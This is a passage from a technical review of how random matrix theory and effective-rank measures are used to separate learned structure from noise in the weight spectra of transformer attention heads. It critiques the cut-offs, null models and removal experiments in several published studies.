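| Null model | What it keeps | What it counts as learned |
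|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian factors with matched energy | The dimensions and the total energy | Singular values more unequal than chance would make them |
| The model's own initial weights | The dimensions and the starting scale | Every change since the start, including overall growth |
| Scrambled trained factors | The individual weights and, if shuffled within columns, the strength of each column | The way the weights line up |

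**Gaussian factors.** It is better to set the variance by matching the energy of the QK matrix, which Λ cannot change, than by measuring the query and key matrices separately. Separate measurements depend on Λ. In the 2 × 3 example, multiplying by Λ raises the predicted noise edge about 25-fold even though the head stays the same.

The drawback is shadowing, as in parallel analysis. Real components also contribute to the energy, so a large one can raise the edge above a smaller one. If 62 squared singular values average 1 and the other two are 40 and 3, the edge is at about 3.3 and the component at 3 fails. Deflation removes the component at 40, which lowers the edge to about 2.1, and the component at 3 then passes.

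**Initial weights.** Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that the spectra of randomly initialised weight matrices match random matrix theory and that deviations appear with training. The initial weights are therefore a natural baseline for studying the effects of training. But if training simply doubled every query and key weight, all the squared singular values of the QK matrix would grow 16-fold. The smallest would be about 6, so all 64 components would lie above the initial edge of 2.04, yet none would be an outlier under the Gaussian null with matched energy. Both results are defensible, because the attention scores would be four times as large, which would change the head's behaviour, but no direction would have grown relative to any other.

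Some of the change in the weight matrices since initialisation is accumulated noise, because each update uses only a small sample of the data. *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues, 2024) therefore models training as a random process acting on these matrices.

The initial null is also harder to apply to GPT-2, because the analyst has to guess the initial weights, whereas the Pythia models come with checkpoints from the start of training onwards. *Basic facts about language model internals*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, suggests, only as a hypothesis, that GPT-2's weights look nearly Gaussian because they did not move far from their initial values. If so, the initial and Gaussian nulls would give similar answers.

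**Scrambled weights.** Shuffling the QK matrix would destroy its rank limit, so the analyst should shuffle the query and key matrices separately and then multiply them. This requires choosing Λ. A natural choice minimizes the two matrices' total energy, which makes each matrix's singular values the square roots of those of the QK matrix.

Scrambling differs most from the Gaussian null when a few weights are extreme. In Conjecture's *basic facts about language models during training*, the weights of Pythia models shift rapidly from a Gaussian distribution to a heavy-tailed one. Scrambling keeps the extreme weights, which can produce large singular values wherever they land, so the threshold rises and fewer components pass. The extreme weights appeared during training, but under a scrambled null they count as background and only their arrangement counts as learned.

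All three nulls assume that some of the trained spectrum is background. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the whole spectrum expected after training, including the outliers and the shape of the bulk. The theory covers a single head with shared query and key weights, trained on synthetic data. For a head in a real language model, nobody knows the task well enough to make the same calculation.

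The Gaussian product with matched energy is the most sensible default for naming roles, because it depends only on the dimensions and the QK or OV matrix. Scrambling within columns is a useful second test. If a component passes the first test but fails the second, its size may come from a few stream coordinates that the head reads strongly, or from a few extreme weights, rather than from a coordinated pattern across the stream. An analyst should then look at those coordinates before naming the component from a list of tokens.

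## Is everything below the noise edge noise?

A component below the noise edge can still be something the network learned. Its size shows only that chance alone could have produced it. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) describes a case in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network perfectly by acquiring the same weights. The two networks have the same design, and the teacher's weights are random. The student's spectrum therefore follows the Marchenko–Pastur law with no outliers, as the teacher's does. Yet the student learned every component, and deleting any of them would make its answers worse.

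Thamm and colleagues also tested trained image classifiers, which looked much more like noise with a few learned components added. In a layer with 512 singular values, most of the spectrum kept roughly its initial shape. The gaps between neighbouring singular values, rescaled to average 1, fitted the known curve for random matrices well. In such matrices, neighbouring values rarely lie very close together. The entries of a random matrix's singular vectors also look like draws from a normal distribution, and in the trained layer only vectors with large singular values clearly deviated from this pattern.

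These tests can find structure that the noise edge misses, because the last one uses the directions as well as the sizes. But they can't prove that a component is noise, because a learned direction that combines many coordinates can have entries that look normally distributed. Thamm and colleagues explain that their approach works well for image classifiers because a low-rank matrix added to the initial weights can encode what these networks learn. An analyst would need to establish that this also holds for attention heads.

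### Counting outliers in eleven models

Dewage and colleagues counted outliers in 11 models, some much larger than BERT-base. In LLaMA-2-7B, the average query matrix had 1,519 outliers among its 4,096 singular values, and these held 88 per cent of the energy. Counts were similarly high in most of the other query and output matrices, which suggests that training strongly affects a large part of the spectrum.

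As with BERT-base, most of this could come from the cut-off. If they use the standard formula for the edge, their low noise estimate puts it at twice the median squared singular value for a square matrix, whereas a correct median-based estimate puts it at 6.1 times the median. The same calculation shows what their cut-off would report for matrices of pure noise:

| Matrix | Shape | Values above cut-off: reported | Pure noise | Energy above cut-off: reported | Pure noise |
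|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B query | 4096 × 4096 | 37% | 31% | 88% | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B value | 4096 × 4096 | 34% | 31% | 79% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B key | 1024 × 4096 | 33% | 13% | 75% | 25% |
| LLaMA-3-8B value | 1024 × 4096 | 21% | 13% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B value | 128 × 896 | 10% | 9% | 16% | 15% |

The key matrices of LLaMA-3-8B are not random, wherever the edge lies. The value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B are almost indistinguishable from noise by this measure. LLaMA-2-7B lies in between. Its query matrices are more concentrated than noise, with the largest 37 per cent of squared singular values holding 88 per cent of the energy, compared with about 78 per cent in a square noise matrix. For its value matrices, the difference from noise is only about 4 percentage points. The published totals don't show how many singular values would remain above a correct edge.

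Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is approximate and that the exact median "differs slightly from this formula". The error is largest for square matrices, although they expect problems mainly in matrices with unusual proportions. For a 1024 × 4096 matrix, the estimated edge is 1.8 times the median, while the true edge is about 2.5 times the median.

The cut-off also affects one of Dewage and colleagues' main comparisons. LLaMA-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, so its value matrices have 1,024 rows instead of 4,096. The average number of value outliers falls about sixfold, from 1,392 in LLaMA-2-7B to 219 in LLaMA-3-8B. The change of shape alone is enough to explain this, because with the same cut-off, pure noise matrices of those two shapes would give about 1,288 and 138 outliers, a ninefold drop. Dewage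 and colleagues instead conclude that sharing makes the learned structure of value matrices more diffuse.

### What happens when the bulk is removed?

Dewage and colleagues also removed either every outlier or the same number of randomly chosen components from below the cut-off. They then tested the models on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Guessing scores about 0.25 on both. The energy shares in the table below are estimates from Dewage and colleagues' average counts, with equal weight for each type of matrix.

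| Components removed | Model | Energy removed | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outliers | Mistral-7B | 73% | 0.814 → 0.256 | 0.627 → 0.269 |
| Bulk, all four matrices | LLaMA-2-7B | 9% | 0.760 → 0.710 | 0.458 → 0.329 |
| Bulk, output only | LLaMA-3-8B | 8% | 0.821 → 0.789 | 0.660 → 0.606 |
| Bulk, value only | LLaMA-3-8B | 15% | 0.821 → 0.649 | 0.660 → 0.254 |

Mistral-7B performs nearly at chance without its outliers, which Dewage and colleagues take as causal evidence that outliers carry most of the learned structure. The evidence is weaker than it seems because they matched the two kinds of removal by number of components but not by energy. Removing the outliers took away roughly eight times as much energy as removing bulk components from LLaMA-2-7B, and a network that loses most of its attention weights would probably fail wherever the cut-off was. The two removals also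 used different models, so their effects can't be compared directly within the same model.

For most of these matrices, deleting even the entire bulk would remove less energy than deleting the outliers. In Mistral-7B's query matrices, the bulk holds only about 12 per cent of the energy. A fairer test would delete just enough outliers to match the energy of a random set of bulk components in the same model, and repeat this for several sets. Dewage and colleagues used only one random set in each bulk experiment and say that a fuller study would average over several.

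The bulk removals are more informative about whether small components are noise. LLaMA-2-7B lost only a tenth of its above-chance score on HellaSwag, but about 60 per cent of it on MMLU. Likewise, when LLaMA-1-7B had three-quarters as many components removed as it had outliers, its HellaSwag score fell only from 0.761 to 0.754, while its MMLU score fell from 0.352 to 0.292. An analyst who had run only HellaSwag might well have called these components noise.

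The most striking result is for the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, where removing 7,013 components, about a fifth of the total, reduced the MMLU score to chance even though all of them were below the cut-off. If the cut-off is too low, this evidence is stronger, because any component below it is also below the correct edge. The score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense where guessing scores about 0.5, fell only from 0.812 to 0.779, so the model had not simply stopped working.

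Components of ordinary size could plausibly matter this much here. Suppose a head's job is to pass on 64 directions of the residual stream unchanged. The best OV matrix for this has 64 equal singular values, so there are no outliers and every component contributes equally. A flat spectrum can therefore mean that a head uses all its capacity. (The spectrum of a value matrix also depends on how training divided the OV matrix between its two factors, so a small value component need not be a small component of the head.) The experiment doesn't show that LLaMA-3-8B works this way, and Dewage and colleagues didn't run a matching test that removed only the value outliers. But it does show that the bulk of these matrices can't be treated as disposable.

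### Outliers at the bottom of the spectrum

The Marchenko–Pastur law has a lower edge as well as an upper one, unless the matrix is square. For a 1024 × 4096 noise matrix, the singular values run from 0.5 to 1.5 in suitable units, so a value of 0.2 is as unlikely as a value of 2. In the 2025 published version of their paper, Staats and colleagues report that trained transformers depart from the law at both ends. They treat random matrix theory as a zero-information hypothesis, so they also count a singular value below the lower edge as evidence of learning.

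To check this, Staats and colleagues compared the weights with the model's activity on real text. An earlier version of their paper, from February 2025, describes the method for BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the vectors entering each matrix and calculated the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are the main directions in which those vectors vary. For each read direction of the weight matrix, they found the largest cosine with any of these eigenvectors. In 768 dimensions, a random direction would reach only about 0.12. In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately after attention, read directions at both ends of the spectrum reached more than 0.5, while those in the middle reached much lower values.

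The pattern in attention matrices is less uniform. In the tenth block of Pythia and Llama, the query, key and value matrices all had large outliers whose read directions overlapped strongly with the activity. Llama's key and value matrices also had small outliers with some overlap. Pythia's key and value matrices are square, so their noise spectrum extends down to zero and leaves no room for outliers below it. Neither model's output matrices had notable outliers or overlap in this block, although Pythia's had some overlap in block 15.

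This is hard to reconcile with Dewage and colleagues, who found an average of 1,490 outliers in the output matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, the version before the one that Staats and colleagues used. Their low cut-off probably explains most of the disagreement, because it would give about 1,288 outliers in pure noise. Staats and colleagues may also have missed some outliers, because they set the noise level from the total variance of each matrix, which makes shadowing possible.

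Overlap with the activity is good evidence that training shaped a component. In Pythia, the overlap was absent at the start of training and had appeared in every type of matrix after 1,000 steps. Overlap is weaker evidence that the model uses the component, because each training update to a matrix is built from its input vectors. Overlap can also fade, and the output matrices of Pythia's block 10 later lost most of what they had gained early on.

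The removal experiments test more directly whether the model uses the small singular values. Staats and colleagues divided Pythia's singular values into ten equal groups by size and deleted one group at a time from every matrix of a given type. They measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing the largest tenth did the most harm. For the query, key and value matrices, the harm then declined steadily towards the smallest tenth, though the smaller groups still contributed. But for the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing some of the middle groups.

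The evidence that small outliers are more important than the bulk comes mainly from feed-forward matrices. In the experiments on attention heads, importance declines gradually as components of the separate query, key and value matrices get smaller, with no drop to zero at the noise edge. These experiments did not test deleting components of a head's QK or OV matrix, which could be ordered quite differently by size.

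Differences in the inputs could explain how a small component matters more than a larger one. A component with a singular value of 0.3 contributes 3 to the output if tokens typically have a coordinate of 10 along its read direction, while a bulk component with a singular value of 1 and a typical coordinate of 1 contributes only 1. Training might have made the singular value small to stop a large coordinate from overwhelming the others. The published paper uses a linear random-matrix model to explain how small components can carry more information than larger ones.

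*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that signals along the directions with the smallest singular values in the embedding and unembedding matrices are responsible for attention sinks, where heads put much of their attention on a token that is not especially relevant, often the first. An analyst who interpreted the residual stream using only the large singular directions of these matrices would miss a signal that strongly affects where heads attend.

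The usual criteria handle small outliers poorly because retention rules and thresholds keep components from the largest down. To keep component 64 of a head, such a rule would also have to keep the other 63. Detecting small outliers is easier, since a test can check the lower edge of the product null as well as the upper edge.

### Removing small components before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues found that the harm from deleting small components depends on whether they are deleted before or after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and deleted a tenth of the singular values from every weight matrix except the embeddings. In one condition they deleted these values before fine-tuning, and in the other they deleted the same tenth afterwards.

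Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the normal variation across five training runs. Deleting it after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. Deleting the largest tenth was very harmful in both cases, and after fine-tuning it reduced accuracy almost to chance. The February version concludes that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. The published version claims more cautiously that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

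The February conclusion could help resolve a disagreement about compression. Staats and colleagues cite one group that found small singular values essential and another that improved a model by deleting them. The first group had fine-tuned its model before deleting anything, while the second did no additional fine-tuning.

But fine-tuning after an early deletion can repair the damage or write the lost information into other components, which is impossible when the deletion comes last. Small components might therefore have mattered even before fine-tuning. A second round of fine-tuning after the late deletion would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy returned, the model would have needed the information, but not those particular components.

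For role attribution, the result means that a cut-off that seems harmless in a base model may discard a relevant part of the spectrum in a fine-tuned version, even if the head's leading directions have hardly moved.

### Spectra with no clear edge

All of this assumes that there is an edge to find. Martin and Mahoney (2018) argue in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* that many trained networks have no singular value size that separates signal from noise. They examined image networks such as AlexNet and Inception and sorted their spectra into five phases, plus a sixth for failed training. In the first phase, the spectrum looks random. In the second, a few values begin to move out of the bulk, and in the third they separate from it completely. In the fourth, the bulk itself starts to decay, and in the fifth the spectrum is heavy-tailed, with singular values at every scale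 from small to very large. The sixth is rank collapse, in which one or a few values dominate and most of the others vanish.

A noise edge suits the third phase, which has a random bulk and a few separate spikes. Martin and Mahoney found spectra like this in small or old networks, but nearly all the large modern ones they examined were heavy-tailed. They also moved a small network through the phases by changing the batch size, the number of training examples used for each update. As they reduced it from 500 to 2, the spectrum changed from random-like to heavy-tailed and accuracy on new images improved. They model the learned part of a heavy-tailed matrix as a random matrix with strong correlations, so a part that looks random is not necessarily noise.

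A simple heavy-tailed spectrum shows the difficulty. Suppose the squared singular values of a head's QK matrix are 64, 32, 21.3, 16 and so on, with component k at 64/k. The 64th value is 1, and there is no break anywhere:

| Criterion | Components kept |
|---|---|
| Largest ratio between neighbours | 1 |
| Product noise edge with matched energy | 6 |
| The same edge after removing those 6 | 12 |
| Removing accepted components until no more pass | about 20 |
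| 90 per cent of the energy | 40 |

Each rule gives a definite number, but none of these numbers marks a change in the spectrum. With a random bulk, repeating the calculation after removing the accepted components should soon give a stable noise level. Here the level keeps falling, because each new noise estimate includes more of the same smooth curve. If each round of deflation adds several more components, the division into outliers and bulk is probably artificial.

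Researchers dispute whether trained spectra are heavy-tailed in the strict sense, meaning that the number of values above a given size falls as a power of that size. Thamm and colleagues tested this in image networks with the Hill estimator, which measures how quickly the tail falls at each point. A power law would give a constant estimate over a wide range, but in most cases they found no such range. Their result weakens the claim that one exponent can describe these spectra, but it doesn't show that they have a sharp edge, since a tail can fade gradually without following a power law.

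There is less evidence on attention heads. *Spectral taxonomy of QK circuits in transformer models*, a forum post inspired by these phases, proposes classifying heads by the spectra of their QK matrices, so that researchers looking for the heads behind a task could check similar ones first. The classification would describe only the shape of each head's spectrum, so showing that heads with the same spectral shape have the same role would require separate evidence.

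Measurements by Dewage and colleagues show that attention weights break the assumptions behind the simple edge. The query matrices of LLaMA-3-8B contain 883,337 weights more than four standard deviations from zero, about 26 times as many as a normal distribution would produce. (Another table in their paper gives 49,133, but this matches the number of spectral outliers and seems to be a mistake.) They also found stream coordinates that are unusually strong across many layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, the query matrices of all 32 layers have much larger weights for coordinate 2533 than for an average coordinate. Unequal columns like these raise the noise edge, so some apparent outliers may be noise.

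### A bulk that contains learned directions

The theory of a single trained head by Boncoraglio and colleagues gives a more precise picture of how learning can alter the bulk. The head has to learn a target matrix S₀, which determines how much attention each token should pay to every other token. Because it shares its query and key weights, the QK matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues are also its singular values. The training examples are random Gaussian vectors, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, limits the size of the solution. When the residual stream is wide and training reaches the best solution, the learned matrix behaves like:

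```
η × positive part of (S₀ + δZ − ε)

δZ    symmetric Gaussian noise, from having limited and noisy data
ε     an amount subtracted from every eigenvalue, from weight decay
η     an overall scale
```

The positive part keeps the eigenvectors and replaces every negative eigenvalue with zero. The noise here comes from learning with limited data and would be present even if the initial weights left no trace. Its eigenvalues have a semicircle-shaped distribution from −2δ to 2δ, so an edge computed from the Marchenko–Pastur law or from the law for a product of two random matrices would be in the wrong place.

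Suppose δ, ε and η all equal 1, and the target has three directions with strengths 3, 1.5 and 0.8. The symmetric version of the formulas for signal plus noise gives:

| Strength in target | Eigenvalue with noise | After weight decay | Squared cosine with true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | none above the edge at 2 | none above the edge at 1 | 0 |

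Weight decay sets about 80 per cent of the eigenvalues to zero. The rest form a bulk between 0 and 1, with two outliers above it. Simulations by Boncoraglio and colleagues agree well with the spectra their theory predicts. With more training data, δ falls and weaker directions emerge from the bulk one after another. If the strengths in the target follow a power law, the learned spectrum can develop a heavy tail as these directions accumulate.

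This explanation of heavy tails differs from Martin and Mahoney's. In the theory, a threshold still separates the directions the head has recovered from those it has not, even when the spectrum looks smooth. But the position of the threshold depends on the amount of data, the noise in the data and the strength of the weight decay.

Boncoraglio and colleagues describe the bulk of small eigenvalues as pure noise from finite samples, but their account of the errors includes target directions that are still "trapped in the bulk". The direction of strength 0.8 is one of these. No single component points along it, so an analyst inspecting the bulk components one by one would miss it. However, if x is a unit vector along this direction and W is the learned matrix, xᵀWx is about 0.31, compared with about 0.08 for an arbitrary direction. The head therefore responds to it roughly four times as strongly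 as to an arbitrary direction, through small contributions from many bulk components.

It is therefore a mistake to name individual components from such a bulk, or to delete the bulk and assume that nothing is lost. An analyst who already has a candidate direction, such as one that an experiment on the model's activity has linked to first names, does better to apply the whole matrix to that direction than to look for a component that matches it. In a matrix of GPT-2's width, the weak direction in this example would then stand out clearly, although it is not visible in the spectrum.

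## What do effective-rank measures say about a head?

An effective-rank measure summarises a head's spectrum as one number, roughly how many components share its energy. It needs no noise edge, so it can describe smooth spectra, where any cut-off is arbitrary. However, researchers use several versions of the measure, and these can rank the same two heads in opposite orders. No version identifies a component whose role an analyst could name.

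### Four ways to count components

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that could take fractional values. In some signal-processing problems, the goal is to find the parameters that make a matrix lose rank. Ordinary rank jumps between whole numbers, so standard optimisation methods can't minimise it. Roy and Vetterli treat the singular values as shares of a total and compute the entropy of those shares, which is highest when they are all equal. Three other common measures use the squared singular values, λ_k = σ_k²:

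```
entropy rank          exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)     with p_k = σ_k / Σσ
participation ratio   (Σλ)² / Σλ²
stable rank           Σλ / λ₁
90 per cent count     smallest k with λ₁ + … + λ_k ≥ 0.9 Σλ
```

The first three equal 1 if the matrix has a single component, and they equal the ordinary rank if all the non-zero singular values are the same. Multiplying the matrix by a constant changes none of the four. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) describes the energy count as a rule of thumb for truncating a spectrum.

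Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, shows that measures like these belong to one family. Each has the form (Σ p_k^q)^(1/(1−q)), where p_k is now component k's share of the energy and a higher q gives more weight to the largest shares. Setting q to 2 gives the participation ratio. As q approaches 1, the formula gives an entropy rank based on squared singular values, and as q grows without limit, it gives the stable rank, which depends only on the largest share. For any spectrum, the stable rank is therefore never higher than the participation ratio, which is never higher than this entropy rank. Mengda Li and Jianfeng Yao prove in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* that the entropy rank with unsquared values, as Roy and Vetterli defined it, is never lower than the squared version.

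The differences can be large. Suppose head A has one squared singular value of 64 and 63 equal to 1, while head B has eight equal values and the rest are zero. The last column gives the values for noise, a product of two Gaussian matrices with GPT-2's dimensions:

| Measure | Head A | Head B | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 8 | 31 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 8 | 55 |
| Entropy rank, squared values | 15.6 | 8 | 59 |
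| Entropy rank, unsquared values | 56.2 | 8 | 63 |
| 90 per cent count | 52 | 8 | 52 |

Head A is more concentrated than head B by the stable rank and the participation ratio, but less concentrated by the other three measures. One large component holds half of head A's energy and dominates the first two measures. The 63 small components hold the other half, and the entropy ranks give them much more weight. The 90 per cent count does not distinguish head A from noise, despite its large component.

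Squaring the singular values exaggerates the differences between them, which lowers the entropy rank. Head A's largest singular value is 8 times each of the others, but its square is 64 times each of their squares. Without squaring, the largest component's share of the total falls from 50 to 11 per cent, and the entropy rank rises from 16 to 56.

For a head's OV matrix, the squared version has a clearer interpretation. Roy and Vetterli justify their measure with a theorem about random vectors whose variance along direction k is σ_k. The entropy rank is then the average number of dimensions needed to describe each vector. But if an OV matrix receives inputs that vary equally in every direction, its output has variance σ_k² along direction k, so the same theorem gives the squared version.

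The measures also differ widely on real data. Del Giudice applied three of them to the correlations between 30 personality scores from 617,180 people. The entropy rank was 17.5, the participation ratio 10.8 and the equivalent of the stable rank 4.4.

Papers also use the names inconsistently. Xu (2026) uses "participation ratio" in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* for the entropy rank with squared values. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) uses "effective rank" for a participation ratio of unsquared singular values, which would be about 40 for head A instead of 3.9. Lee uses "effective rank" for the energy count. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a reported effective rank.

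### What would a random head score?

A participation ratio of 55 out of 64 might look like mild concentration, but it is what noise produces. *Differential Functionalism* describes the participation ratio as the rank, penalised for unevenness in the squared singular values. With r non-zero values, this gives:

```
participation ratio = r / (1 + variance/mean²)
```

For the product of two Gaussian matrices, scaled so that the mean is 1, the equation for the null spectrum gives a variance of 2c, where c = d_h/d. The upper edge is at 2.04, so for GPT-2:

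```
participation ratio = 64 / (1 + 2/12) = 54.9
stable rank         = 64 / 2.04       = 31.4
```

Random draws should rarely move the participation ratio by more than one component, so chance would not explain the difference between the baseline and a head with a value of 50, even though the two are close.

The baseline also depends on the number of heads per layer, because c is one divided by that number when the heads divide the residual stream equally. The noise baseline is 80 per cent of d_h in Pythia-70M, which has 8 heads per layer, and 95 per cent in Pythia-12B, which has 40. A head that scores 80 per cent could therefore be indistinguishable from noise in Pythia-70M but clearly concentrated in Pythia-12B.

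### Trained heads against the baseline

In *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, Angerami measured the participation ratio of every head's QK matrix and divided it by d_h. Most GPT-2 heads were close to the noise prediction, with a slight dip in the middle layers. The smaller Pythia models were also close to it, but the larger ones had systematically lower ratios. Larger models usually have more heads per layer, which raises the noise prediction, so they fall further below it than the raw ratios suggest.

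Angerami interprets the lower ratios as a sign that heads in larger models are more specialised. On this view, high ratios produce diffuse attention, which might explain why GPT-2's attention patterns are hard to interpret. Neither conclusion follows from the participation ratio alone. Doubling all the query and key weights would make a head's attention much sharper without changing its participation ratio. Wang, Variengien and colleagues also assigned roles to 26 heads in GPT-2 small, which suggests that not all of its heads are hard to interpret.

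A participation ratio near the baseline does not rule out an outlier either. In Lee's data, the largest QK component of the median GPT-2 head holds 5 per cent of the energy, compared with 3.2 per cent for noise, which gives the head a stable rank of about 20, well below the baseline of 31. But if the other 63 components look like noise, the participation ratio is still about 52. Someone who checked only the participation ratio would conclude that training had hardly changed this head, although its first component lies above the noise edge.

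Lee's figures also cast doubt on Angerami's estimate that the largest squared singular value in most GPT-2 heads is only about 4 times the smallest. The median head in Lee's data needs 61 components to reach 99 per cent of the energy, so the last three hold at most 1 per cent. If the largest component holds 5 per cent of the energy, the ratio is at least 10 and probably nearer 15. The typical spectrum would then be wider than that of noise, for which the ratio is about 5.4. The two estimates would agree if Angerami's 4 were a ratio of unsquared singular values.

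Effective ranks of the separate weight matrices are less useful. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed them for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found averages fairly close to 64, though some heads had noticeably lower values, especially in their output matrices. A random matrix of the same shape would score above 61 with either entropy formula, so a high average is unremarkable. The low values are hard to interpret because a change of basis inside the head can raise or lower them without affecting its behaviour.

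### Why do the scores need so few components?

Lee compared two counts for each head: the components needed for 90 per cent of the energy of the QK matrix, and the number needed for 90 per cent of the energy of the attention scores it produces on real text. The texts were 256-token extracts from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith. Before decomposing the scores, Lee subtracted each row's average, which softmax ignores. The table gives the median across heads and adds the count for a noise product of the same dimensions:

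| Model | d_h | QK matrix | Noise product | Scores on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 52 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 55 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | about 107 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | about 105 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | about 109 | 10 |

Lee describes the weight spectrum as flat in every model and concludes that the low rank of the scores comes from the data. The description fits GPT-2, where the median head needs almost as many components as noise, but not the other models, whose QK matrices need about 30 to 40 per cent fewer components than noise. Like Angerami's participation ratios, these counts suggest that training concentrates the weights more in larger models. Lee's comparison did not show this because it had no random baseline.

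The difference between weights and scores is real, though, and could arise because tokens vary more along some directions than others. Suppose all 64 singular values of a QK matrix are equal, and tokens vary ten times as much along one pair of read directions as along each of the others. That component contributes variation of size 10 × 10 = 100 to the scores, compared with 1 for each of the others, so it accounts for more than 99 per cent of the scores' energy even though its singular value is no larger than the rest.

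Low-rank scores do not show that a head has learned a low-rank role. A head with random weights might also produce concentrated scores on the same text, because the concentration could already be present in the residual stream. Running the same texts through random query and key matrices would test this. The four rotary models add a complication because their scores include position-dependent rotations, while the QK matrix that Lee analyses is the one for a distance of zero.

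Lee argues that the difference rules out compressing heads with a fixed projection, because the useful directions change with each text. Sanyal and colleagues provide a partial counterexample by ranking QK components once, on a calibration set, and keeping the same ones for every input. They rank each component by its singular value and the geometric mean of the token variances along its two read directions, so a component scores zero if tokens do not vary along either one of them.

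A fixed selection of components can work when data guide it, at least for a model fine-tuned on one task. With such a selection, the heads in the last four layers of RoBERTa-base could lose more than half of their components with almost no effect on question answering. Calibrating the selection on 100 examples gave almost the same result as calibrating it on 19,548.

The number of components that a head retains does not measure how much the discarded ones matter. Sanyal and colleagues truncated an image classifier, ViT-B, three layers at a time, discarding 10 per cent of the importance score each time. Truncating the first three layers reduced the model's computation by 2.47 per cent and its accuracy from 81.1 to 77.2 per cent. Truncating the last three reduced computation by 0.62 per cent, which implies that about a quarter as many components were removed, but accuracy fell further, to 71.6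 per cent.

### Can two measures reverse a conclusion?

Li and Yao found a striking conflict when they tested a simplified model of attention on GPT-2. For each head, they computed the singular values of the attention scores, placed them in descending order along the diagonal of a new matrix, and applied the usual causal mask and softmax. They then compared the spectrum of this model with that of the head's real attention matrix. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the medians across heads and documents were:

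| Measure | Real attention | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.18 | 27.5 |
| Entropy rank, unsquared values | 314 | 95 |

Real attention is 23 times as concentrated as the model by stable rank, but more than three times as spread out by entropy rank. The spectra seem similar by a third measure, the average difference between corresponding singular values, which had a median of only 0.09, down from 0.30 for texts of 64 tokens. Li and Yao point out that this average can be small even when a few leading values differ greatly.

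Squaring the singular values is enough to explain the reversal. A stable rank of 1.18 means that one component holds about 85 per cent of the energy. Even if the other 1,023 components shared the rest equally, the entropy rank with squared values could not exceed about 4.5. For the simplified model, it must be at least 27.5, the model's stable rank. So a typical real attention matrix would be more concentrated than the model by every measure that uses squares. The high entropy rank of 314 comes from a long tail of small singular values that hold little energy but add up when they are not squared.

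Some of that tail may have nothing to do with learning. Suppose every attention score is zero, so each token averages itself and all earlier tokens. Li and Yao prove that the stable rank of this attention matrix grows logarithmically with text length, whereas the unsquared entropy rank grows as a power of text length. A head that has learned nothing can therefore have a high entropy rank only because tokens cannot attend to later ones.

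For 1,024 tokens, this averaging head has a stable rank of at least 1.9, so the real median of 1.18 is even lower. Attention sinks on the first token plausibly explain this, because they make the rows of the attention matrix nearly identical, which brings its stable rank close to one. The low stable rank may therefore reflect a common default rather than a specialised role.

### Measuring what heads write

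Other researchers apply effective rank to the vectors that attention adds to the residual stream, which depend on real inputs as well as the weights. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 10 million such vectors from each of several places in a model. The entropy rank of the attention outputs was about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 90 per cent for the residual stream and the feed-forward outputs. They found the same pattern across GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, and trace much of it to the output matrix, which shrinks some directions of the heads' combined activity.

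They also measured how many components the model needs in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Restoring the largest 39 per cent of the attention output's components recovered 99 per cent of the performance lost by removing the output entirely. For the feed-forward output, about 95 per cent were necessary. Counting all singular values above 1 per cent of the largest instead gives 75 per cent for the attention output. One could therefore claim that the same layer writes to about 1,600, 2,500 or 3,100 of 4,096 dimensions, depending on the criterion.

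Wang, Ge and colleagues used the measurement to improve their training of sparse autoencoders, networks that try to split activity into interpretable features. Many of the features never became active. Starting the features inside the subspace that attention uses, together with a modified optimiser, reduced the share of inactive features from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent. But the 60 per cent figure describes the sum of all the heads in a layer, so it gives no count for an individual head.

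Xu's measurements of individual heads are the best evidence that effective rank can help locate important ones. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random seeds on stories mixed with a codeword-retrieval task. For each head, Xu calculated the entropy rank of its outputs over a batch of inputs and summed the excess above one over the course of training. These totals identified the heads that performed the retrieval, which were different for each seed, without using task labels. In one of the models, removing four such heads cut accuracy from about 96 to 20 per cent, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect.

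Xu states that effective rank does not distinguish induction heads from previous-token or duplicate-token heads. In models with about a billion parameters, the heads that scored highest on it were mostly general-purpose ones in the first two layers. Xu uses effective rank only to narrow the search, then identifies roles by checking which tokens each head attends to and tests the candidates by removing them.

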